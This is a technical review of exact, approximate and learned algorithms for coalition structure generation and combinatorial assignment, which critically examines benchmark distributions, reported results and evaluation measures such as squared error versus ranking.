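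*A hybrid exact algorithm for complete set partitioning* (Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, 2015) presented ODP-IP, which belongs to this family and became the usual benchmark for new exact algorithms. Changder, Aknine and Ramchurn (2020) presented a successor, ODSS, which divides the groups between IDP and IP so that the two overlap less. They reported improvements of up to 54.15% over earlier algorithms.

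More recent work chooses in advance which coalition sizes dynamic programming should split. Taguelmimt and colleagues take this approach in their 2026 paper on subspace-focused search, which shares its title with a 2022 conference paper. Their algorithm, SEFAR, has a preparatory step that needs only the number of agents, not the coalition values. For every set of coalition sizes, this step estimates how long it would take to split all coalitions of those sizes. It then selects a few sets that together cover every group of structures. SEFAR runs a separate process for each selected set in parallel.

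For eight agents, SEFAR uses three processes. The first splits coalitions of sizes 2, 7 and 8, the second splits those of sizes 5 and 8, and the third splits those of sizes 2, 4 and 8. Only the second can reach structures with sizes 2, 3 and 3, by splitting the eight agents into coalitions of 5 and 3, then the 5 into 2 and 3. The longest process makes 967 splits, fewer than IDP's 1,373, but the three together make 2,271. At this size, SEFAR's speed advantage over IDP therefore comes from using several processors at once.

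Even without using bounds to discard groups, SEFAR took at most 7.9 seconds for 22 agents, compared with 24.7 for IDP and 19.8 for ODP. Taguelmimt and colleagues also compared SEFAR with bounds against two hybrids, ODP-IP and BOSS, on nine kinds of values and 15 to 22 agents. SEFAR was faster on some kinds, about equal on others, and slower than ODP-IP on one.

The researchers did not compare SEFAR with SMART, which several of them had published in 2024. SMART also selects coalitions for dynamic programming in advance, and it combines this with a branch-and-bound search of the groups. Its designers wanted to avoid the very long running times of earlier hybrids on some kinds of values. Without a direct comparison, the 2026 results can't show that SEFAR is the fastest exact algorithm.

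### Why the test values matter

Researchers almost always test these algorithms on random values. Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings used six distributions, and later papers have kept most of them. In the table, s is the number of agents in the coalition.

| Distribution | Value of a coalition |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Any number from 0 to s, all equally likely |
| Normal | Normally distributed with mean 10s and standard deviation 0.1 |
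| Modified Uniform | Any number from 0 to 10s, plus, with probability 20%, a bonus of up to 50 |
| Modified Normal | As for Normal, plus the same chance of a bonus |
| NDCS | Normally distributed with mean s and standard deviation √s |
| Agent-based | Each agent has a random power p of up to 10 and adds a random amount from 0 to 2p to each coalition |

Plain dynamic programming takes the same time on all of these. The running time of branch and bound depends on how soon it finds a good structure and how far the other groups' bounds exceed that structure's value.

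The Uniform distribution makes many groups easy to discard. No coalition can be worth more than its size, so with 20 agents no structure can exceed 20. The best of the 524,287 splits into two coalitions typically falls only about 0.02 short of 20, while the best single-agent coalition typically falls about 0.05 short of its maximum of 1. So once the algorithm has checked the splits into two, it can usually discard every group that includes a single-agent coalition, which is 490 of the 627 groups.

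*An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* introduced NDCS ("normally distributed coalition structures") because the older distributions were biased. Under NDCS, the means of the coalition values in a structure add up to n, and so do their variances. Every structure's total value therefore has the same distribution, however many coalitions it contains.

Bounds are less effective here. With 20 agents, the best of the nearly 52 trillion structures is worth at most 55.5 on average. But the group of structures made up of ten pairs has an upper bound of about 58.6, because the bound is ten times the value of the best pair. IP therefore usually can't discard this group without searching it.

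The distribution also affects what an optimality ratio means. Under Normal, every structure of 20 agents has an expected value of 200 and a standard deviation of at most 0.45, and the best structure is worth less than 204 on average. A structure picked at random would therefore achieve about 98% of the optimum, so a ratio of 0.98 on this distribution is no evidence that a solver, learned or not, has found a good structure.

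### Exact solutions when groups get tasks

Präntare and Heintz first solved combinatorial assignment exactly with branch and bound. Their algorithm groups the assignments by the number of agents on each task, so those with three agents on the first task and one on the second are in a different group from those with one on the first and three on the second. They could not prove that this algorithm avoids checking all mⁿ assignments of n agents to m tasks.

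In their paper on hybrid dynamic programming, Präntare and Heintz obtained a better bound. Let w(U,k) be the highest total that the agents in U can earn on the first k tasks. With one task, all of them must do it, so w(U,1) = v(U,t₁). With more tasks, the algorithm tries every possible group C for the last one:

$$w(U,k) = \max_{C \subseteq U} \left\{\, v(C,t_k) + w(U \setminus C,\, k-1) \right\}.$$

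C may be empty, which means no agent does task k. For each task, each agent is in C, in U but not in C, or outside U, so there are 3ⁿ combinations per task and about m·3ⁿ steps in total. With 20 agents and eight tasks, the algorithm needs about 28 billion steps, whereas an exhaustive search would check more than 10¹⁸ assignments. With only two tasks, checking all 2ⁿ assignments is faster.

Präntare and Heintz then combined this recurrence with branch and bound. The hybrid searches one group of assignments at a time and stores results it may reuse. They compared the three algorithms on random problems with 14 agents and eight tasks, using 100 problems per distribution. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the longest in brackets.

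| Values | Branch and bound | Dynamic programming | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.10 (0.55) | 0.87 (1.01) | 0.04 (0.06) |
| Normal, mean 1, variance 0.01 | 0.77 (3.26) | 0.87 (0.93) | 0.06 (0.23) |
| NDCS | 0.90 (2.12) | 0.87 (0.90) | 0.07 (0.11) |

Branch and bound alone was about as slow as dynamic programming on two of the three distributions, and its longest runs were much slower. The hybrid was the fastest on all three. With 18 agents, eight tasks and normally distributed values, it took about three seconds, while the earlier algorithm and CPLEX, a commercial integer programming solver, each took about three minutes.

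The hybrid also finds good solutions long before it finishes. With 13 agents and 14 tasks, it scored at least 95% within 10 milliseconds and 99% within about 0.9 seconds on the slowest distribution. Präntare and Heintz set 0% at the worst possible assignment and 100% at the best. This scale is stricter than the optimality ratio when no assignment has a negative value, because a solver gets credit only for value beyond what the worst assignment earns. To be usefully faster, a learned method would have to find good assignments for a problem of this size within a few milliseconds.

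In the first two distributions, a coalition's value doesn't depend on its size, and even an empty coalition gets a random value. Few real tasks are like that, so these times are a better guide to how the algorithms compare than to how long a real assignment would take.

### The practical limit

When coalitions can have arbitrary values, exact algorithms reach their limit between 25 and 40 agents. Rahwan and colleagues wrote in their 2015 survey that the best hybrid solved random problems with 30 agents in seconds on a desktop computer, but was unlikely to solve problems with 40 or more. Published tests often stop earlier. Tests of the 2012 hybrid ended at 25 agents, and Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings estimated some of the longer running times because the runs would have taken more than a day. General-purpose software reaches its limit sooner. CPLEX ran out of memory at about 20 agents when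 researchers gave it one yes-or-no variable for every coalition.

Memory requirements alone make the problem difficult to solve for 40 agents. At eight bytes per value, the table of coalition values takes up 8.6 gigabytes for 30 agents, 275 gigabytes for 35 and 8.8 terabytes for 40. The machine Taguelmimt and colleagues used for their tests had 256 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the table for 35 agents. A better search algorithm avoids this limit only if it can work without the table, as the methods for agents of a few types do.

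Filling the table can also take longer than the search. If a route planner or simulation needs one millisecond per coalition, calculating all the values takes about 17 minutes for 20 agents, nine hours for 25 and twelve days for 30. Published running times usually exclude this time, because the test programs draw the values at random and store them before timing starts.

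## Approximation without learning

The guarantees described so far are weak. The search by Sandholm and colleagues guarantees 2/n of the optimum, which is only a tenth for 20 agents. Searching longer improves the fraction, but can require examining many more structures. Rahwan and colleagues compare three search orders for nine agents, which have 21,147 coalition structures. Guaranteeing half of the optimum requires examining about 10,000 structures in the order that Sandholm and colleagues chose, about 21,000 (nearly all of them) in an order by Dang and Jennings, and about 2,000 in one by Rahwan and colleagues.

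Service and Adams (2010), in *Approximate Coalition Structure Generation*, were the first to guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum, one eighth, in time proportional to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of agents. No algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the optimum in much less time, because it has to read the value of every coalition.

### Dynamic programming that stops early

A later version of the algorithm, which Rahwan and colleagues describe, lets the user choose a fraction 1/r. It works in three steps:

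1. For every coalition C, find f†(C), the value of the most valuable single coalition inside C. This takes about n·2ⁿ steps.
2. Run dynamic programming only for coalitions of at most n/r agents. This gives f(C), the highest total that the agents in C can earn.
3. Choose the C from step 2 with the highest f(C) + f†(A∖C). Divide C in the best way, keep the best single coalition among the other agents, and group any leftover agents arbitrarily.

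In the four-agent example with r = 2, dynamic programming covers only single agents and pairs. Choosing C = {1,2} gives 7 plus 3 for the best coalition among agents 3 and 4, or 10 in total. Choosing {3,4} gives 4 + 7 = 11, and choosing {1,3} gives 6 + 6 = 12. The algorithm finds the optimum here, although it guarantees only half the optimal value.

The guarantee comes from dividing the coalitions of an optimal structure into r groups whose total values are as equal as possible. The most valuable group, G, has at least 1/r of the optimal value. If D is the most valuable coalition in G, then every other group H is worth at least as much as G without D, because otherwise moving D to H would make the totals more equal. So D and H together are worth at least as much as G.

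At least one of the r groups has at most n/r agents. If that group is G, dynamic programming finds a division of its agents that is worth at least as much as G. If it is some other group H, dynamic programming does the same for H, and D is still available among the remaining agents. In both cases, step 3 finds a total that is at least 1/r of the optimum.

The table leaves out smaller factors in the growth rates. The last column counts the steps of dynamic programming for 30 agents.

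| Guaranteed fraction | Time grows like | Steps for 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum itself | 3ⁿ | 206 trillion |
| 1/2 | 2.83ⁿ | 9 trillion |
| 1/3 | 2.38ⁿ | 40 billion |
| 1/4 | 2.09ⁿ | 304 million |
| 1/5 | 2ⁿ | 43 million |

Accepting less than a fifth saves almost no computation, because the first step already takes about 16 billion comparisons for 30 agents. The algorithm also needs the full table of coalition values, so it doesn't handle many more agents than exact algorithms do. On problems of the same size, it is most useful when the coalition values make branch and bound slow.

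In theory, the time needed to guarantee half of the optimum is enough to guarantee nearly all of it. The core operation of dynamic programming takes two functions on sets, f and g, and finds the highest f(T) + g(S∖T) over all parts T of each set S. *Approximate Min-Sum Subset Convolution* (Stoian, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds at least 1 − ε of each maximum in time that grows like 2.83ⁿ/√ε. Stoian applies this kind of approximation to other problems, such as colouring graphs, but it also works for coalition structures if no value is negative. Combining v with itself gives the best division of every set into at most two coalitions. Combining the result with itself allows up to four, and five rounds are enough for 30 agents. If the error is at most 0.2% per round, the result is guaranteed to be at least 99% of the optimum.

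Stoian's method saves no time on problems of realistic size. It makes about √(2ⁿ) calculations of n²·2ⁿ steps each, and the total falls below 3ⁿ steps only above about 175 agents.

Rounding the values gives an even better result in theory. Let W be the highest coalition value. Rounding every value down to a multiple of εW/n lowers a structure's value by at most εW, and the rounded values are small enough for the 2ⁿ method of Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto. In practice, that method is slow even when the values are small.

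### Greedy methods

With hundreds of agents, a solver can examine only a tiny share of the coalitions, so it usually can't guarantee the quality of its solution. One way to reduce the work is to ignore large coalitions. A thousand agents can form about 10³⁰¹ coalitions, but only 167 million have three members or fewer.

Shehory and Kraus, among the first to write algorithms for coalition formation, used such a limit. According to Rahwan and colleagues, the agents in this method negotiate over who evaluates which coalitions, then repeatedly add the best remaining coalition to the structure and drop every candidate that overlaps with it. With a limit of two members, the four-agent example begins with {1,2}. If "best" means the highest value, {3,4} comes next, because it is worth 3 and a single agent is worth only 2, and the total is 10. If "best" means the highest value per member, agents 3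 and 4 stay alone, and the total is 11.

A greedy method can repeatedly choose the coalition with the highest total value among those that have at most k members and don't overlap earlier choices. If no value is negative, the result is worth at least 1/k as much as the best structure under the same size limit, because each choice rules out at most k of that structure's remaining coalitions, none of them worth more than the chosen one. But the best structure under the limit may be worth far less than the best one without it, for instance if only the grand coalition has positive value.

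Limiting the number of coalitions with more than one member, instead of the size of coalitions, avoids this problem. Rahwan and colleagues prove that the best structure with at most k such coalitions achieves at least k/⌊n/2⌋ of the optimum, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half the number of agents, rounded down. In the four-agent example with k = 1, that structure is {1,2},{3},{4}, which is worth 11 and is guaranteed to achieve at least half the optimum. Finding the best structure under this limit can still be hard.

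C-Link, which Farinelli and others published in 2013, is the merging procedure from the first section. It makes at most n − 1 mergers and compares at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs before each one, so its running time grows like n³. A program that stores earlier comparisons needs the values of only about a million coalitions for 1,000 agents.

C-Link can't undo a merger, so in the four-agent example it is stuck at a total of 11 once it has joined agents 1 and 2. A method that can also split coalitions or move agents can reach 12, but only by first accepting a worse structure. For example, moving agent 2 into agent 4's coalition lowers the total to 10, and moving agent 1 into agent 3's then raises it to 12.

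### Accepting a temporary loss

Simulated annealing accepts such losses at random. Keinänen applied it to coalition structures in 2009. The algorithm starts with a random structure and repeatedly picks a random neighbour, which it reaches by splitting a coalition, merging two or moving an agent. It always accepts a better structure. It accepts a worse one with probability

$$e^{(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}})/\tau},$$

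where τ is a number called the temperature. After each step, the algorithm multiplies τ by a constant slightly below 1. At τ = 1, it accepts the move from 11 to 10 in the example about 37% of the time. At τ = 0.2, it does so less than 1% of the time. The search therefore wanders at first and later settles near a good structure. If the temperature falls too quickly, the search can get stuck at 11, just as C-Link does.

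GRASP builds a coalition structure by adding one agent at a time, either alone or to an existing coalition, choosing at random among the placements that raise the total value most. After each addition, it tries to improve the unfinished structure by splitting or merging coalitions and by swapping or moving agents. It repeats the whole process many times. Rahwan and colleagues judged in 2015 that GRASP was probably the best heuristic of this kind.

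Monte Carlo tree search also starts again many times, but it remembers which early choices led to good results. Each round begins at the root of a tree of possible choices. A common rule, known as UCT, is to take the branch i with the highest

$$\bar{V}_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_i}},$$

where V̄ᵢ is the average result of earlier rounds through that branch, Nᵢ is their number, N is the number of rounds through the parent and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. When the round leaves the explored part of the tree, the algorithm adds a new branch, completes the structure with random choices and records the result along the path.

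A tree search can find the optimum of the four-agent example even if it only merges coalitions. A round that starts by joining agents 1 and 2 cannot exceed 11. A round that starts by joining 1 and 3 has three possible next mergers, and one of them, joining 2 and 4, gives 12. C-Link cannot recover from a bad first merger, but a tree search can try a different one in the next round. CSG-UCT, which Wu and Ramchurn published in 2020, applies this kind of search to coalition structures and can handle hundreds of agents.

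### SALDAE

SALDAE, an algorithm presented by Taguelmimt and colleagues in 2025, searches a graph of coalition structures. Two structures are neighbours if a single split or merger turns one into the other. The algorithm generates the neighbours of its current structure, then moves to the most valuable structure it has generated but not yet expanded, even if that structure is worse than the current one. It keeps the best structure found so far, so it can stop at any time.

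Suppose the search starts with each of the example's four agents alone. The six possible mergers lead to structures worth 11, 10, 10, 8, 8 and 7. The search moves to {1,2},{3},{4}, worth 11, where C-Link would stop because no neighbour is worth more than 10. SALDAE keeps a reserve list of all structures worth less than 99.5% of the best one and turns to it when it runs out of better ones. The list includes {1,3},{2},{4}, worth 10, and merging agents 2 and 4 then gives {1,3},{2,4}, worth 12.

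SALDAE runs several searches in parallel. One starts from the grand coalition, one from the structure in which every agent is alone, and the others from random structures. If two searches generate the same structure, only one of them keeps it. In the example, the search from the grand coalition finds the optimum with its first split.

A coalition of 1,000 agents can split in more than 10³⁰⁰ ways, so SALDAE can't generate every neighbour of a large structure. Instead, it draws a random batch of neighbours. If at least one passes a threshold, which starts at the value of the best structure so far, SALDAE keeps the best of the batch. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold halfway towards the value of the best neighbour drawn and tries again.

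Whenever a search finds a new best structure, it builds a path from the previous best one and evaluates every structure along the way. The path can pass through the structure in which every agent is alone or through the grand coalition. With n agents, if the two structures have a and b coalitions, the first route takes 2n − a − b steps and the second takes a + b − 2. These add up to 2n − 2, so the shorter route never takes more than n − 1 steps. A third route first matches the coalition sizes and then swaps agents.

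Taguelmimt and colleagues argue that two good structures probably have useful features, so a small change to them may lead to a better one. The route they chose after testing doesn't fit this argument well, because it splits the old structure until every agent is alone and then merges agents to form the new one, breaking up even the coalitions that the two structures share. With this route, SALDAE found the optimum in 79% of runs on uniformly distributed values, compared with 70% for the route through the grand coalition. On the other nine distributions, the three routes tested were less than five percentage points apart. Taguelmimt and colleagues credit the paths with part of SALDAE's success, but they don't compare runs with and without paths.

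The main tests compared SALDAE with CSG-UCT and PICS, using 4 to 20 agents. PICS, an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers, rearranges coded descriptions of coalition structures. The table shows how often each algorithm found the optimum in 2,000 runs per distribution.

| Values | SALDAE | PICS | CSG-UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 100% | 87% | 1% |
| Exponential | 91% | 7% | 5% |
| Cauchy | 86% | 8% | 2% |
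| Gamma | 81% | 10% | 4% |
| Uniform | 79% | 8% | 5% |
| Beta | 74% | 25% | 26% |
| Zipf | 64% | 13% | 5% |
| Agent-based Normal | 29% | 7% | 8% |
| Agent-based Uniform | 28% | 4% | 5% |
| Normal | 26% | 5% | 4% |

SALDAE was clearly ahead on every distribution. On three of them, it missed the optimum in more than 70% of runs, but its solutions still achieved over 99% of the optimal value. Such a high percentage is weaker evidence of quality when structures differ little in value. Under the Normal distribution described in the previous section, even a random structure achieves about 98%.

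The algorithms had unequal computing power, with SALDAE using ten processor cores, PICS twenty and CSG-UCT one. Taguelmimt and colleagues therefore also ran SALDAE with a single search on one core. It still found better solutions than the other two, even though PICS kept its twenty cores. This check supports SALDAE's lead but not the size of the gap between 91% and 5%, because it measured the quality of the solutions rather than how often they were optimal. CSG-UCT also ran for only 100 rounds, the number its designers suggest. Taguelmimt and colleagues did not test GRASP, simulated annealing or C-Link.

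The time limit matters more for judging whether SALDAE is useful on small problems. Taguelmimt and colleagues stopped it as soon as the exact solver ODP-IP had found the optimum, so in the 9% of runs on exponential values where SALDAE failed, ODP-IP had succeeded in the same time. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2024) report in *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* that their newer exact solver, SMART, was faster than ODP-IP on every distribution they tested, so using it to set the limit would leave SALDAE even less time. For up to 20 agents, an exact algorithm is therefore the better choice unless the time available is very short.

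SALDAE is meant for problems with hundreds or thousands of agents, where nobody knows the optimum. Taguelmimt and colleagues use a relative measure there, the gain rate. It is the value of an algorithm's solution divided by the best value found by any algorithm tested. They first divide both values by the value of leaving every agent alone, but this cancels out. If three algorithms find structures worth 60, 57 and 54, their gain rates are 1, 0.95 and 0.9, whether the optimum is 61 or 600.

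By this measure, and with the same time limit, SALDAE beat PICS in most tests. Its lead was clearest on the Gamma, Exponential and Normal distributions and on the benchmarks named after disaster response and electric vehicles. The two were about equal on Beta and Uniform values. These results are a good reason to prefer SALDAE to the other algorithms tested, but they don't show how close it comes to the optimum. Tests on large problems with a known optimum could show this. For example, with pair weights on a tree, the optimum is easy to compute even for thousands of agents.

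### A claim of near-optimal results in polynomial time

Majumdar (2025) claims in *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* that greedy and related simple heuristics find nearly optimal structures in polynomial time with high probability, and that dynamic programming and integer programming need exponential time to find anything as good. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

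The result concerns one random model. There are k "template" coalitions T₁, …, T_k that don't overlap, and each template Tⱼ has a positive weight wⱼ. A coalition S earns the weight of every template it contains, plus random noise ξ(S):

$$v(S) = \sum_{j:\; T_j \subseteq S} w_j + \xi(S).$$

Apart from the noise, this problem needs no search, because any structure that keeps every template together is optimal, and the grand coalition always does. Suppose there are six agents and two templates, {1,2,3} with weight 10 and {4,5} with weight 6. The grand coalition contains both templates, so it is worth 16, and no structure can be worth more. An exact solver that checks the grand coalition first therefore has a solution as good as the one Majumdar's theorem guarantees for the heuristics, up to the noise.

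Majumdar's lower bound for dynamic programming avoids this objection only by assuming that the algorithm handles small coalitions first and can't return the grand coalition before reaching it. The bound also requires every template to contain at least half of the agents, which allows at most two templates. For integer programming, the proof relies on the claim that the solver can't rule out large parts of its search early. This could make the solver slow to prove that a solution is optimal, but it doesn't stop the solver from finding a good one.

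The noise is also a problem for the main theorem. The proof assumes that ξ(S) stays below 2σ√(ln 2n), where σ measures the size of the noise, for every coalition that contains at most one template. There can be about 2ⁿ such coalitions, or about a million with 20 agents, but Majumdar's calculation supports the limit for only a few dozen of them. Some will almost certainly exceed it, and the true optimum can include these coalitions because of their high values.

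The heuristics and the exact methods also get different information. The heuristics start with a list of candidate coalitions that includes all the templates, while the exact methods have to consider every possible coalition. Finding the right candidates is most of the work in a large problem. An exact solver given only the k templates could select them all, since they don't overlap.

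## Learning to estimate what an unfinished assignment can become

A greedy method judges each step by the total it gives immediately and ignores the later gains that step rules out. Given the highest total still reachable after each possible step, a solver could place the agents one at a time and never have to undo a choice. Computing these totals exactly is as hard as solving the whole problem. In *Towards Utilitarian Combinatorial Assignment with Deep Neural Networks and Heuristic Algorithms*, Präntare, Tiger and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to estimate them for combinatorial assignment. Präntare and colleagues extended the method in 2022 and tested it on more kinds of values.

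### The best total still reachable

Let V(P) be the total value of the coalitions in a partial assignment P as they stand. Let V*(P) be the highest total that a complete assignment can reach if every agent already placed keeps its task. Put the agents in any order, and write P + (i→t) for P with the next agent, i, added to task t. Then

$$V^*(P) = \begin{cases} V(P) & \text{if every agent has a task,} \\ \max_{t}\; V^*\big(P + (i \to t)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

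Take three agents and two tasks, t₁ and t₂, with the following values. An empty task is worth 0.

| Coalition | On t₁ | On t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 5 | 3 |
| {2} | 3 | 2 |
| {3} | 2 | 3 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 7 |
| {1,3} | 6 | 5 |
| {2,3} | 9 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | 8 |

The calculation runs backwards. Once agents 1 and 2 have tasks, only agent 3 is left, and V* is the better of two totals.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total if agent 3 takes t₁ | Total if agent 3 takes t₂ | V* |
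|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | t₁ | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| t₁ | t₂ | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| t₂ | t₁ | 12 | 8 | **12** |
| t₂ | t₂ | 9 | 8 | 9 |

V* is therefore 9 if agent 1 takes t₁ and 12 if agent 1 takes t₂. A solver that follows V* puts agent 1 on t₂ and the other two on t₁, which is the optimum. If it instead follows the current total, it puts agent 1 on t₁, because 5 is more than 3, then puts agents 2 and 3 on t₂ and ends with a total of 9. Moving a single agent cannot improve that result.

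The order of the agents makes no difference to V*(P), which depends only on who is already on which task.

### Labels from small remainders

Training an estimator requires partial assignments together with their true V*. Präntare and colleagues get these by leaving only a few agents unplaced, so the remainder is a small assignment problem. In that problem, adding a set S of agents to task t is worth v(Cₜ ∪ S, t), where Cₜ is the coalition already there. In the example, with agent 1 on t₂, two agents remain. Putting both on t₁ is worth 9, and t₂ is still worth 3, so V* is 12.

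Ten unplaced agents can be assigned to ten tasks in ten billion ways, but an exact solver based on dynamic programming can find the best one in milliseconds. Präntare and colleagues drew 10,000 random partial assignments for each number of unplaced agents from 1 to 10 and solved for the best way to complete each assignment. They used 90% of the resulting 100,000 examples for training and 10% for checking progress. Training minimises the mean squared error, the average of (V*(P) − f(P))², where f(P) is the program's estimate.

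This supplies as many examples as needed without solving the full problem. But the examples cover only the end of the process. With 25 agents, each example has at least 15 already assigned, so a solver that starts from nothing has to make its first 14 choices using estimates for assignments outside the range of the training data. The examples are also random, while a good search spends its time on partial assignments that are much better than random ones.

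Labels can also be produced without an exact solver. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes training in which the target for a state comes from the program's estimates for the states one step further on. For assignment, the label would be the right-hand side of the recurrence with f in place of V*. Such training could cover any number of unplaced agents, but errors in the estimates would get into the labels.

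### Three estimators

The feedforward network passes its inputs through several layers in one direction. For 25 agents and ten tasks, it receives 251 numbers. The first 250 form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. An entry is 1 if the agent is assigned to that task and 0 otherwise. The last number is the current total, V(P).

The second estimator uses boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Präntare and colleagues used a standard program, XGBoost. Its input is the current total plus one number per agent, which is 1 to 10 for the agent's task or 0 if the agent is unplaced. In early trials, the trees worked much better with this input than with the table of zeros and ones.

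A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Here each item consists of a placed agent, its task, and how much the agent added to the total when it joined. The agents have no natural order, so the network has to learn that different sequences can describe the same partial assignment. This was a handicap, as Präntare and colleagues expected. The recurrent network did about as well as the feedforward one when there were as many unplaced agents as in training, but its estimates quickly became inaccurate as that number grew.

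### How accurate the estimates were

The main baselines were two versions of local search. Both move single agents to better tasks until no move helps, but one starts by placing the remaining agents at random and the other by placing them greedily. A prediction by either network took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as one run of local search. Präntare and colleagues therefore let local search restart until it had used at least as much time as the feedforward network, and kept its best result.

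The experiments used problems with ten tasks and 15, 20 or 25 agents. They tested 20 random partial assignments for each number of unplaced agents and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the mean squared errors for 25 agents, where lower is better. In the table, "local search" refers to the better of its two versions.

| Values | Local search | Feedforward | Boosted trees | Recurrent |
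|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | **0.06** | 13.90 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | **0.06** | 0.17 | 0.73 | 5.65 |
| Sparse normal: mean 1 for 1% of values, 0.1 for the rest | 6.31 | 1.01 | **0.83** | 29.07 |
| Sparse uniform: up to 1 for 1% of values, up to 0.1 for the rest | 5.48 | 4.70 | **1.17** | 8.82 |
| Pairwise: a random weight for each pair of agents on each task | **0.011** | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1.31 |
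| Coalition structure: uniform, the same on every task | **0.09** | 0.23 | 0.57 | 8.64 |
| Capacity: the sum of the agents' profits if they fit, otherwise 0 | 0.36 | **0.14** | 1.55 | 18.94 |
| Auction: 1,000 random bids, everything else 0 | 0.12 | **0.08** | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Across all eight distributions and three sizes, a learned estimator had the lowest error in 13 of 24 cases and local search in nine, with two ties. Präntare and colleagues conclude that their heuristics outperform the state of the art in several benchmarks, which is fair for prediction error.

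Learning has its largest advantage over local search on the sparse normal values. Local search's error of 6.31 corresponds to a typical miss of about 2.5. A rare good coalition is worth about 0.9 more than an ordinary one, so local search typically falls short by the extra value of nearly three good coalitions, while the boosted trees are typically off by about one.

Local search did far better than the network on pairwise values. This is surprising because pairwise values have a pattern to learn. With 25 agents, 3,000 weights determine all the values, and the estimators had 90,000 training examples. But local search can look up the value of any coalition while it runs, whereas the network has only what it learned in training.

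The coalition structure distribution is the most relevant to the original problem, and local search performed best on it at all three sizes. The distribution also imitates that problem imperfectly. An exact conversion needs as many tasks as agents, but these tests had only ten tasks, which allowed at most ten coalitions. When values don't depend on coalition size, more coalitions usually mean a higher total, so this limit excludes many of the best structures.

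On the capacity values, local search was better than the network with 15 agents (0.01 against 0.06) and 20 agents (0.12 against 0.62), and the network was better only with 25. The auction row with 25 agents needs some care because there is little to predict. When ten agents are unplaced, about 97% of random partial assignments can no longer win any of the 1,000 bids, so nearly every correct answer in the training data is 0.

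For some distributions, the exact solver could not solve the larger remainders, so Präntare and colleagues left those cases out. The averages for 25 agents therefore don't always cover the early stages of an assignment, when a good estimate would be most useful.

Finding suitable network sizes and training settings for these results took four days, with 44 experiments running at once.

### Why a low error can go with bad choices

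A greedy solver reaches the optimum if its estimator has no error, but it may not reach it if the estimator has even a small error, because the solver uses only the order of the estimates. In the three-agent example, agent 1's two options have V* values of 9 and 12. The solver picks the wrong task with estimates of 10.6 and 10.4, whose mean squared error is 2.56, and the right task with estimates of 5 and 8, whose mean squared error is 16.

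This effect can be large when coalition values are normally distributed. Suppose one agent is unplaced. Whichever task it joins, one coalition's value changes from one random draw to another, so the gain is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.02. The best of ten such gains averages 0.22, with a variance of about 0.007. A rule that estimates V* as the current total therefore has a mean squared error of about 0.054, while a rule that adds 0.22 to the current total has an error of only about 0.007. Yet both rules rank any set of options the same way, since adding 0.22 to every option doesn't change their order.

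With 15 agents, the feedforward network's reported error on normal values is also 0.007, averaged over 1 to 14 unplaced agents. The two figures cover different cases, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, an error this low doesn't prove that the network has learned anything about particular coalitions, because it could come largely from using the current total and an average gain for each number of unplaced agents.

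Squared error also puts local search at a disadvantage. Local search builds a complete assignment, so its estimate is an achievable total that can never exceed V*, and all its errors are underestimates. Adding the average shortfall to each estimate would lower the squared error without changing which option looks best. Präntare and colleagues made no such correction, and how much of the 6.31 on sparse normal values it would remove can't be determined from the averages they report. Local search also gives the user a complete assignment, whereas the network gives only an estimated value.

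Research on automated planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, supports the distinction between estimating states' values accurately and ranking the states correctly. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, found that heuristics trained to rank states correctly outperformed those trained by least squares. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates how a heuristic can be exactly right for every state on the best plan and still lead a greedy search away from that plan.

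Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, compared the two kinds of training inside complete A* searches. A* always continues from the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. They tested eight kinds of puzzle and planning problem, some in several sizes. In all 16 comparisons, the search solved more problems with an estimator trained for order than with one trained on squared error. On elevator problems, it solved 91% with training for order and 36% with squared error.

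Part of that gap arose because squared-error training in Chrestien's experiments used only states on the best path, so the network never trained on a bad one. This doesn't apply to Präntare and colleagues, whose random partial assignments include plenty of bad ones. But even a ranking method restricted to states on the best path solved 75% of the elevator problems, so the choice of measure seems to matter too. Training an estimator to rank options would be easy to try in combinatorial assignment. The exact solver could compute V* for each of the ten tasks the next agent might take, and the estimator would learn to rank the best one first.

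### One value function at a time

The estimators receive only the current assignment of agents to tasks and its total value, so they have to learn anything else about the value function in training. In their first paper, Präntare and colleagues state that they stored the value function that produced the training examples and used it again in the tests. The 2022 paper doesn't state this, but its estimator's inputs imply it. With pairwise values, for example, drawing new weights would invalidate everything the network had learned about which agents work well together.

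The tests measure how well an estimator handles new partial assignments of the problem it was trained on, not how well it would handle a new problem of the same type. A company whose values change every week would have to generate new examples and retrain the estimator each time.

Most of the distributions also leave little to learn about individual coalitions. All except the pairwise and capacity distributions draw coalition values at random, regardless of who the members are, so knowing the value of {1,2,3} on a task gives no information about {1,2,4}. With 25 agents and ten tasks, there are usually more than 335 million values, and each training label gives only the sum of ten of them. An estimator can learn typical totals and how they depend on the number of unplaced agents, but little about which coalitions are good. With 15 agents, there are only 327,680 values, so it may memorize some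 of the best ones, which appear in many optimal completions.

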